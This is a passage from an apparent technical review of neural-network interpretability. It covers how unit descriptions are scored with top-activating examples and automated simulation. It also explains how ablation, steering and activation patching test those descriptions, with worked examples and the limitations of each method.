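Removing the quotation marks reduces the unit's activation to almost nothing in both rows, while switching from a song to a film hardly changes it. These four sentences show that the unit responds to the quotation marks rather than to songs, which thousands of natural sentences might not show. If every quoted title in a corpus belonged to a song and every song title had quotation marks, two of the four cells would be empty, and more text from that source would not fill them.

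This is an intervention on the input, and it helps separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears alongside the cause, as synthetic images were supposed to do. The inputs also stay readable and close to natural. Huang and colleagues built sets of inputs in the same way, using templates such as "The year after Y is" in which only Y changes. For images, Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe MAIA, a language-model agent that can generate an image, edit it, check the unit's new activation and choose the next experiment.

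Changing only one thing is hard. Removing quotation marks also changes how the sentence is split into tokens, and "The band played Blue River again" is a slightly odd sentence. Similarly, hiding a patch of a photograph adds edges around the patch. A single pair is therefore weak evidence. A good test uses many pairs with different wording and includes some changes that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "again" with "twice". Even then, minimal pairs only show what changes the activation in the sentences tested. Finding out how often the unit fires for some other reason still requires measuring recall on natural data.

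### Automated scoring and its choice of test inputs

People can't read thousands of sentences for each unit when a network has hundreds of thousands of units. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced a way to automate this work. GPT-4 read a neuron's top-activating excerpts and wrote a description. Then, given only the description and some other text, GPT-4 guessed the neuron's activation on each token. This step is called *simulation*, and the description's score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and its announcement reported that more than 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700.

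The method made progress by treating a description as a prediction, but its weakness is the text used for scoring. Random excerpts are the natural choice, but most neurons fire so rarely that a small sample often contains no activations to correlate with the predictions. If a unit fires on 1 per cent of sentences, ten random sentences will contain no activations about 90 per cent of the time. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported *top-and-random* scores, computed on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. Atkinson and Feucht note that these were more encouraging than the random-only scores, which were generally low.

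They were more encouraging partly because the test is easier. A test of the song unit might use five of its top 20 sentences and five random ones. The five top sentences all fit the description. A random sentence contradicts the description only if it is one of the 20 song sentences that don't activate the unit or the 70 sentences about something else that do. These make up 0.9 per cent of the corpus, so a description with a recall of 0.30 and a precision of 0.60 would get a perfect result about 96 per cent of the time (0.991⁵).

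Huang and colleagues made a similar argument about a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". Their results suggest that this matters in practice. All 300 neurons they tested had top-and-random scores of at least 0.8, but among these neurons, higher scores did not go with better precision and recall (correlation −0.1). The OpenAI team had seen signs of the problem too, and its 2023 paper credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the descriptions were overly broad.

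### Which scores notice a wrong description?

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores used to rate descriptions. They started with a description known to be right and a list of labels marking which inputs fit it. In the *missing-labels test*, they removed about half of the labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. In the *extra-labels test*, they added labels to random inputs until the number of labels had roughly doubled, as if the description were too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of units.

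This is a low bar, and most of the 18 scores failed to clear it.

| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | correlation, cosine similarity, F1, overlap, area under the precision–recall curve |
| Fail on missing labels | precision, mean activation difference, inverse AUC, inverse balanced accuracy |
| Fail on extra labels | recall, AUC, balanced accuracy, top-and-random correlation |
| Fail both | accuracy, rank correlation |
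| Unclear | weighted mutual information, inverse area under the precision–recall curve |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the song description's F1 is 0.40. Overlap, the score from Network Dissection, is the number of sentences that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these. Here it is 30/120, or 0.25. AUC is the chance that an input that activates the unit gets a higher predicted value than one that does not. The "inverse" scores swap the roles of unit and description.

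Most of the failures happen because units fire rarely. The song description is 99.1 per cent accurate because 9,880 of the 10,000 sentences neither fit it nor activate the unit. Predicting that the unit never fires is 99.0 per cent accurate. Scores that give this much weight to inputs where the unit is inactive barely change when a description is wrong about the few inputs that matter.

Ordinary correlation passes both tests, but it often fails the extra-labels test when computed only on top-activating and random inputs. Suppose a description fits exactly the 100 sentences out of 10,000 that activate a unit, and the extra-labels test wrongly labels 100 more. Oikarinen and colleagues scored units on 25 top and 25 random inputs. The 25 random sentences would include none of the wrongly labelled ones about 78 per cent of the time (0.99²⁵), so the score usually couldn't change. In their experiments,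 adding wrong labels lowered the score for only 60 per cent of units, compared with 99.9 per cent when they used all the inputs.

People are commonly asked whether a unit's top examples fit its description. This measures only recall, so it can't detect a description that is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues also class the two-photograph task of Zimmermann and colleagues as close to AUC, which has the same bias.

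Passing is necessary but not sufficient, so Oikarinen and colleagues also used units with known roles to test how well each score ranks the right description above wrong ones. Correlation did best, followed by cosine similarity, although cosine similarity is sensitive to a unit's average activation. Most of these units were in a network's final layer, and the ranking of scores might differ for units in earlier layers.

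### Scores in 2026

Tests that combine top-activating and random examples are still in use. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), for example, checks its descriptions on 10 top-activating tokens and 15 random ones. Newer studies have also found problems other than how the examples are sampled.

Chen tested how well a simple rule could score on *fuzzing* without using the description. In fuzzing, a language model sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description. Neuronpedia had stored about 1,000 such tests for 500 features of GPT-2 Small, and had cut the activating passages so that the strongest activation usually fell on the middle token. Chen's rule answered yes whenever the middle token was marked. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating passages) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the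 language models that had read the descriptions.

Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. This required guessing the program's random seed, and the 0.979 score depends partly on that guess. A rule that only counts the marks doesn't depend on it and scored 0.969. OpenAI's 2023 data has a similar flaw, because it lists each neuron's five top sequences first. Predicting activity throughout those five gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

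A high score alone therefore isn't evidence for a description, although this doesn't prove that the language models took the shortcut, and Chen did not find that it changed which features scored best. The obvious control is to give the scorer another feature's description. When Chen did this on passages cut at random positions, the average correlation for an open 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.194 to 0.019. The model was therefore using the descriptions, although the correlation was low even with the correct ones.

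Scores also depend on choices that should not matter. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features from each of two language models, changing one step of the procedure at a time. When they drew new examples from the same corpus, the simulation scores of individual features showed essentially no consistency between draws. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as two random selections would. The average scores stayed fairly steady, which hid this inconsistency.

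Changing the corpus also changed the order of the features. Some of this may reflect real differences, since a feature can be specific to one kind of text, but van der Ben and colleagues found it even between The Pile and C4, which are both general collections. They used small samples of short passages, and larger samples would presumably give steadier scores. Until someone shows that, a score from one sample is weak evidence about any particular feature.

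A description can also be accurate without being specific. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), more than 100 features share the description "plural nouns". If that description predicts each feature's activations well, the usual scores will be high for all of them, because each feature is scored separately. To tell two such features apart, a researcher needs inputs on which only one fires, and a description that predicts which one.

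### What the activations leave out

If a unit fires on every full stop and nowhere else, the description "full stops" has perfect recall and precision on any corpus, and every minimal pair confirms it. OpenAI's announcement points out that such a neuron could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. It could also have no effect, if no later part of the network responds to it. The activations would be the same on every input in all three cases, so no choice of inputs can distinguish the cases by activations alone.

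Huang and colleagues describe this as the difference between information a unit encodes and information the network uses. The strongest claims on Leavitt and Morcos's scale are about use. If a network relies on single neurons to process curves, ablating a curve neuron should make the network worse at recognizing round objects, and ablating neurons that are more selective for curves should do more damage.

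## What does intervening on a unit add to its description?

Intervening on a unit shows how its activation affects the network's output. A description such as "dog head" usually comes from the inputs that activate the unit, so it covers only what makes the unit respond.

A unit can respond to dog heads without affecting the output, and it can also have a large effect on the dog score without responding to dogs in particular. In the second case, for example, its activation might be nearly the same on every photograph, and later layers might rely on that constant value.

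### Ablation, steering and patching

Here, y(x) denotes the output of interest on the input x, such as the network's score for "dog", and y(x; f ← a) denotes the same output when the experimenter sets the unit's activation to a and lets the later layers compute as usual.

In ablation, the experimenter runs the network on photographs of dogs and records the scores. They then run it on the same photographs again, but replace the unit's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs. With zero, the effect is the average drop,

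$$E = \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\,\big[\,y(x) - y(x;\, f \leftarrow 0)\,\big].$$

If the network uses a "dog head" unit to recognize dogs, ablating it should lower the dog score on photographs of dogs and hardly change the car score on photographs of cars.

In a steering experiment, the experimenter takes photographs without dogs, fixes the unit's activation at a high value and checks whether the dog score rises. In a language model, the generated text should start to mention dogs. A positive result shows that the unit can influence the output, but not that it does so at its normal activation levels.

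Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. The experimenter runs the network on a source input x′, such as a dog photo, and saves the unit's activation f(x′). Then they run the network on a base input x, such as a cat photo, replacing f(x) with f(x′). If the description is right about what the network uses, the dog score should rise.

Patching avoids the arbitrary choice of zero or a high value, because f(x′) is the unit's actual activation on another input, x′. It also allows more exact predictions. If a unit holds the year mentioned in a sentence, ablating it should make a language model worse at questions about years, but patching it should make the model answer as if the sentence mentioned the year in x′.

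### A control for the dog-head unit

Suppose the dog score averages 0.80 over a set of dog photographs and falls to 0.50 when a researcher ablates the "dog head" unit. The researcher then ablates 20 other units, one at a time, chosen at random from units in the same layer with similar average activations and outgoing weights. The dog score falls by 0.28 on average. The 0.30 drop is therefore weak support for the description, because ablating comparable units lowers the score almost as much.

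Someone who knew only which layer the unit was in would have predicted a drop of 0.28. The description improves that prediction by 0.02, which may be due to chance. If the drops for similar units have a standard deviation of 0.05, about a third of those units lower the dog score more than the "dog head" unit does.

A second comparison, with photographs of cars, shows whether the effect is specific to dogs. The table contrasts the example with a result that would support the description.

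| Ablated | Drop in dog score on dog photographs | Drop in car score on car photographs |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog head" unit, in the example | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Matched random units, in the example | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| "Dog head" unit, in a supportive result | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Matched random units, in a supportive result | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The comparison units need to be about as active as the unit being tested, because ablating an inactive unit does nothing and any active unit would look special next to a random selection of mostly inactive ones. But if the researcher matches only on activation over dog photographs, many of the comparison units may be dog units too. An equal drop would then show only that the tested unit matters no more than they do. Matching on average activation over all kinds of photographs makes this problem less likely.

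### Swapping activations to test OpenAI's descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons on inputs and found that they had modest precision and recall. They then used patching experiments to test whether the model uses these neurons to represent the concepts in their descriptions. The descriptions were about as useful as random selection for finding neurons that affect the model's answers.

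In one example, the model completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter then runs "The year after 2000 is", copies the activation of a supposed "years" neuron from that run into the 2023 run, and checks whether the answer becomes 2001. The share of prompt pairs for which the output changes as predicted is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

The full experiment covered a few broad concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which appear in the descriptions of about 80,000 neurons (27 per cent of the total). Huang and colleagues built two tasks for each concept, such as naming the capital of a country or putting a verb into the past tense. They used only prompts that the model completed correctly, and made 256 pairs for each task.

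They also patched many neurons at once. For each concept, they ranked neurons by the score OpenAI's method gave the matching descriptions, then patched the top 1, 6, 12, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. They compared these neurons with a random selection and with the neurons whose activations best separated the concept's words from other words in the test sentences.

The neurons selected by activation had by far the largest effect. Those selected by description did about as well as random ones on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where they did better than random neurons but still much worse than those selected by activation. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that best tracked the concept, which is still more than a thousand neurons, accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

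Activation evidence is therefore of some use for finding neurons that matter. Neurons that tracked a concept closely tended to affect answers about it, although this comparison had the advantage of using the test sentences to choose the neurons. Most of the information seems to have been lost when GPT-4 turned a few top-activating excerpts into a phrase and a score.

OpenAI's descriptions were only meant to predict activations, so a neuron described as "years" could fire on years and still fail this test. But on most of these tasks, using the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit would have worked no better than choosing at random.

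### Descriptions built from outputs

If a unit's top-activating examples give little information about its effect, researchers can base its description on the effect instead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of doing this for sparse-autoencoder features and neurons in four language models.

One method, VocabProj, multiplies the vector v that the feature adds to the model's running state by the matrix that turns the final state into word scores:

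$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v).$$

Here W_U is that matrix and LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The result w has one number per token in the vocabulary, and a language model writes a description from the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest values. Computing w takes a single matrix multiplication and, like the search for next-token neurons, needs no dataset. But the method assumes that the vector reaches the output mostly unchanged, and it works worse for features in early layers.

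TokenChange measures a feature's effect by steering. It runs 32 short random prompts, runs them again with the feature fixed at a high activation, and lists the tokens whose scores changed most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every description on both inputs and outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they steered the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model then read the description and picked which of the three sets of texts matched it, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

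Descriptions from top-activating examples did better on the input test, while descriptions from outputs did better on the output test, often by large margins. This held even for a method that writes several descriptions from top examples and keeps the one that best predicts activations. That selection step improved the input score, but the method still did worse than output-based descriptions on the output test. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

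One feature activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, and steering it makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that it promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone. In a hand-checked sample of 100 features whose descriptions passed both tests, the input and output descriptions were similar for 41 and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, the output description was either broader or covered another aspect of the feature.

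The output test somewhat favours TokenChange because it checks descriptions by steering, which is also how TokenChange builds them. The test is also fairly easy, since a vague description can be enough to pick one set of texts out of three. Even so, the best scores were only about 66 per cent for features of the running state and 45 to 50 per cent for features and neurons inside the layers. Both methods can only describe effects that show up as words, so a feature that tracks position in a sentence would be hard for them to describe.

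Output descriptions also helped show that some features had been wrongly labelled "dead" because of the choice of dataset. Neuronpedia had given some features of the model Gemma 2 2B this label because nothing in its probe dataset activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output descriptions of 1,850 such features to write prompts, which activated 62 per cent of the features in the running state and 9 per cent of those inside the layers.

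### Blue feathers and sand

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) tested labels for image features by suppressing those features. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on a late layer of CLIP. One feature was active on the wing of a blue jay, and its top-activating images suggested the label "blue feathers".

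To edit a feature, they convert the layer's activations into features, change one value, convert back and add the autoencoder's original reconstruction error. Everything except the edited feature cancels, which leaves

$$x' = x + (a' - a)\,d,$$

where x is the original list of activations, a and a′ are the feature's old and new values, and d is the direction the autoencoder uses to write the feature back. An imperfect reconstruction therefore can't be what changes the output.

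Reducing the "blue feathers" feature changed the classifier's prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. This supports the label more than a drop in the blue-jay score alone would, because if the label is right, similar birds without blue plumage should also become more likely.

Another experiment used DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, to label each region of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" feature everywhere in the image changed the labels of sandy regions to "earth, ground" and "water", and barely affected the labels of other regions. Those other regions serve as a control, since a disruptive edit would probably have changed their labels too.

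But these are selected examples, and the main experiments did not suppress random features for comparison. Clark's nutcracker may already have been the network's second-ranked prediction for that photograph. If so, suppressing any feature that supports "blue jay" could have produced the change. Suppressing other features that are equally active on the wing would test this. So would suppressing "blue feathers" in photographs of other blue birds, where the new prediction should again be a similar bird of a different colour.

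### Neurons that reveal the task and neurons that affect it

Two studies from late 2026 show in more detail how activation evidence and causal evidence can differ. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ranked the same neurons by both kinds of evidence. They gave five language models a record with a website's domain name and numerical IP address, and asked for one of the two. They first used ablation to find between one and nine attention heads per model that mattered for this task. An attention head moves information between positions in a text, and they call each dimension of its output a neuron.

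For the causal ranking, they set each neuron to zero and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell. For the information ranking, they measured how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether the prompt asks for network information or for a sum such as 67 + 14:

$$IG = H(Y) - \sum_b P(b)\,H(Y \mid b).$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the type of prompt, b is one of eight activation ranges, and the sum is the uncertainty that remains once we know the range. This calculation uses only activations, so it would give the same result even if the neuron had no effect on the answer.

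The two rankings put the same neuron first in only one of the five models. In three others, the top neurons differed but were in the same head, although one of those models had only one head. In the fifth, the top neurons were in different heads.

In Qwen3-8B, the clearest case, the activation of the neuron with the largest measured effect barely distinguished network questions from other prompts. A detector using that activation had an AUC of 0.665, where 0.5 is chance, and random neurons from the same head averaged 0.633. A detector using the whole head scored 1.000. Someone describing that neuron from its activations would probably not have guessed that it mattered for this task.

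Some of the disagreement may come from the rankings. The sums come without any record, so many neurons probably separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, which makes the choice of the top neuron nearly arbitrary. Kadir and colleagues also ran the procedure only once per model. A repeat might select different neurons, but the weak detector in Qwen3-8B doesn't depend on small differences between neurons' scores.

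### Is the causal set unique, and does it transfer?

If ablating a set of neurons changes a model's answer, that doesn't show that the set has anything to do with the question's content. Yavuz (2026) demonstrated this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* with 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that had to choose the right capital from two options.

Setting the neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while ablating 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held for rephrased and new questions. These results meet the usual standards for success, but the preference barely changed when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals. The activations were almost the same for every question, so they couldn't indicate whether the answer was Paris or Stockholm. The model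 seems to depend on this constant value, which zeroing removed.

The random-neuron control could not reveal this, because random neurons didn't supply the same constant. Testing a description such as "capital cities" requires a control that keeps the unit's activation in its normal range and changes only the content, for example by replacing the activation with one from another question.

A demonstration by the company Goodfire inspired Yavuz's other experiment. Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons from a larger model, which then answered a riddle about the film with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character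 of The Lion King?"

The model then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three small models. Patching random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each set of 12 neurons and found that the whole set was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer, so "these neurons produce the answer" may be true of several groups. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was higher). This makes sense, because a small intervention is enough to change a low-confidence answer. Yavuz chose the cutoff between lower and higher confidence after seeing some of the data, so the pattern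 needs to be tested on new data.

The sets transferred well to rephrased versions of the same question. Across all subsets, the effects on the original and rephrased questions had rank correlations of about 0.98. The sets transferred poorly to other two-step questions, where patching typically removed only 9 to 18 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. On their own questions, patching removed more than 150 per cent, reversing the preference. These neurons are therefore much more specific to one question than those in the capitals experiment.

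That still doesn't make "Simba" a good description of them. When Yavuz patched in activations from an unrelated two-step question, the preference for the right answer fell by 85 to 92 per cent. So roughly half of the effect came from disturbing the original answer, not from supplying the intermediate one.

### When an intervention misleads

Other parts of a network can compensate for an ablated unit. Yavuz cites earlier findings that backup attention heads take over when the main ones are removed, and that later layers make up for missing earlier ones. If a unit normally adds 0.30 to the dog score, and a backup unit adds 0.25 when the first is ablated, the score drops by only 0.05. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the unit. Ablating several units together can reveal the backup, but the researcher has to guess which ones to ablate.

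Forced activations can also put the network in a state that no real input produces. Steering a unit to a high value obviously risks this, but it happens with patching too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a simple geometric reason. Suppose that a layer has two units and that all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8) are both natural. Copying the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives (0.8, 0.8), which is outside the circle, at 1.13 from the origin, even though each unit's value occurs in a natural activation.

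The same paper finds that several standard techniques, including reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, often produce such states. These states aren't always harmful, since the difference may not affect later layers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes several attempts to reduce the problem, such as replacing activations only with ones from other real inputs, or using a generative model to move altered activations closer to natural ones.

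Patching along a chosen direction can mislead in a less obvious way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can change the output as predicted even when the network doesn't normally use that direction. Their smallest example is a network that returns its input unchanged. It turns the input x into three hidden values and then computes the output:

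$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

All the information passes through h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but can't affect the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

We now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) in the base run and (5, 0, 5) in the source run. The patch copies the source's position along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if v carried the input. But the difference along v came entirely from h₁, and the patch moved part of it into h₂, where it could affect the output. Copying h₁ and h₂ in full would have left the output at 1.

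Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In each prompt, two people such as Mary and John go somewhere together, then John gives something to the other person. The model must fill in the name that has appeared only once, here Mary. The researchers searched one layer's hidden neurons for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. Patching along that direction removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, although patching the entire layer slightly increased that preference.

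They then removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output. This should have made little difference if the model used the direction, but the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. They ran the same check on a direction in the model's running state, where earlier work had led them to expect the signal, and its effect fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also argue that the practical examples result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the toy example leaves room for doubt, because a rotation of the hidden values can make v look like the normal route. It isn't settled how common the problem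 is. The risk is probably greatest when researchers choose a direction because patching along it works, so it makes sense to repeat Makelov and colleagues' check in those cases.

### An effect is also an average over some inputs

Causal tests don't escape the choice of dataset. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes this explicit by writing the result of an intervention experiment as

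$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim D \times \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,],$$

where Y is the measured score, D is the distribution of inputs X, and Π is the distribution of interventions I. Changing either distribution can change θ, even though the network stays the same.

Asiaee's experiments vary the interventions. One compares a network that recognizes handwritten digits with a smaller version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. To test whether the two work alike, the experiment swaps activations between images in both networks and counts how often their answers agree. They agreed 99 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent.

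The measured effect of an intervention can depend just as much on the inputs. Suppose that ablating a "dog head" unit lowers the dog score by 0.50 on close-ups and by 0.05 on distant dogs. The average effect is 0.455 in a dataset where 90 per cent of the dogs are in close-up and the rest are distant, but 0.095 where only 10 per cent are in close-up. A researcher using the first dataset would call the unit essential for recognizing dogs, while one using the second would call it minor, much as researchers described the same BERT neuron differently when they used different corpora.

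Yavuz's sets of neurons had large effects on one two-step question but small effects on others. Kadir and colleagues found that detectors can also work on one dataset and fail on another. For Qwen3.5-9B, the neuron with the largest measured effect identified network questions perfectly on the original data (AUC 1.000). On internet records from another source, with trivia questions as the contrast, its AUC was 0.285, so it was wrong more often than right. Detectors that used whole heads still had AUCs of at least 0.971.

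Researchers can handle this as they would for top-activating examples, by measuring the effect separately on each source of inputs. As a control, they can also measure the effect of intervening on matched random units with the same inputs. Without that control, a larger effect on close-ups might only mean that the dog score on close-ups is more sensitive to any change in that layer.
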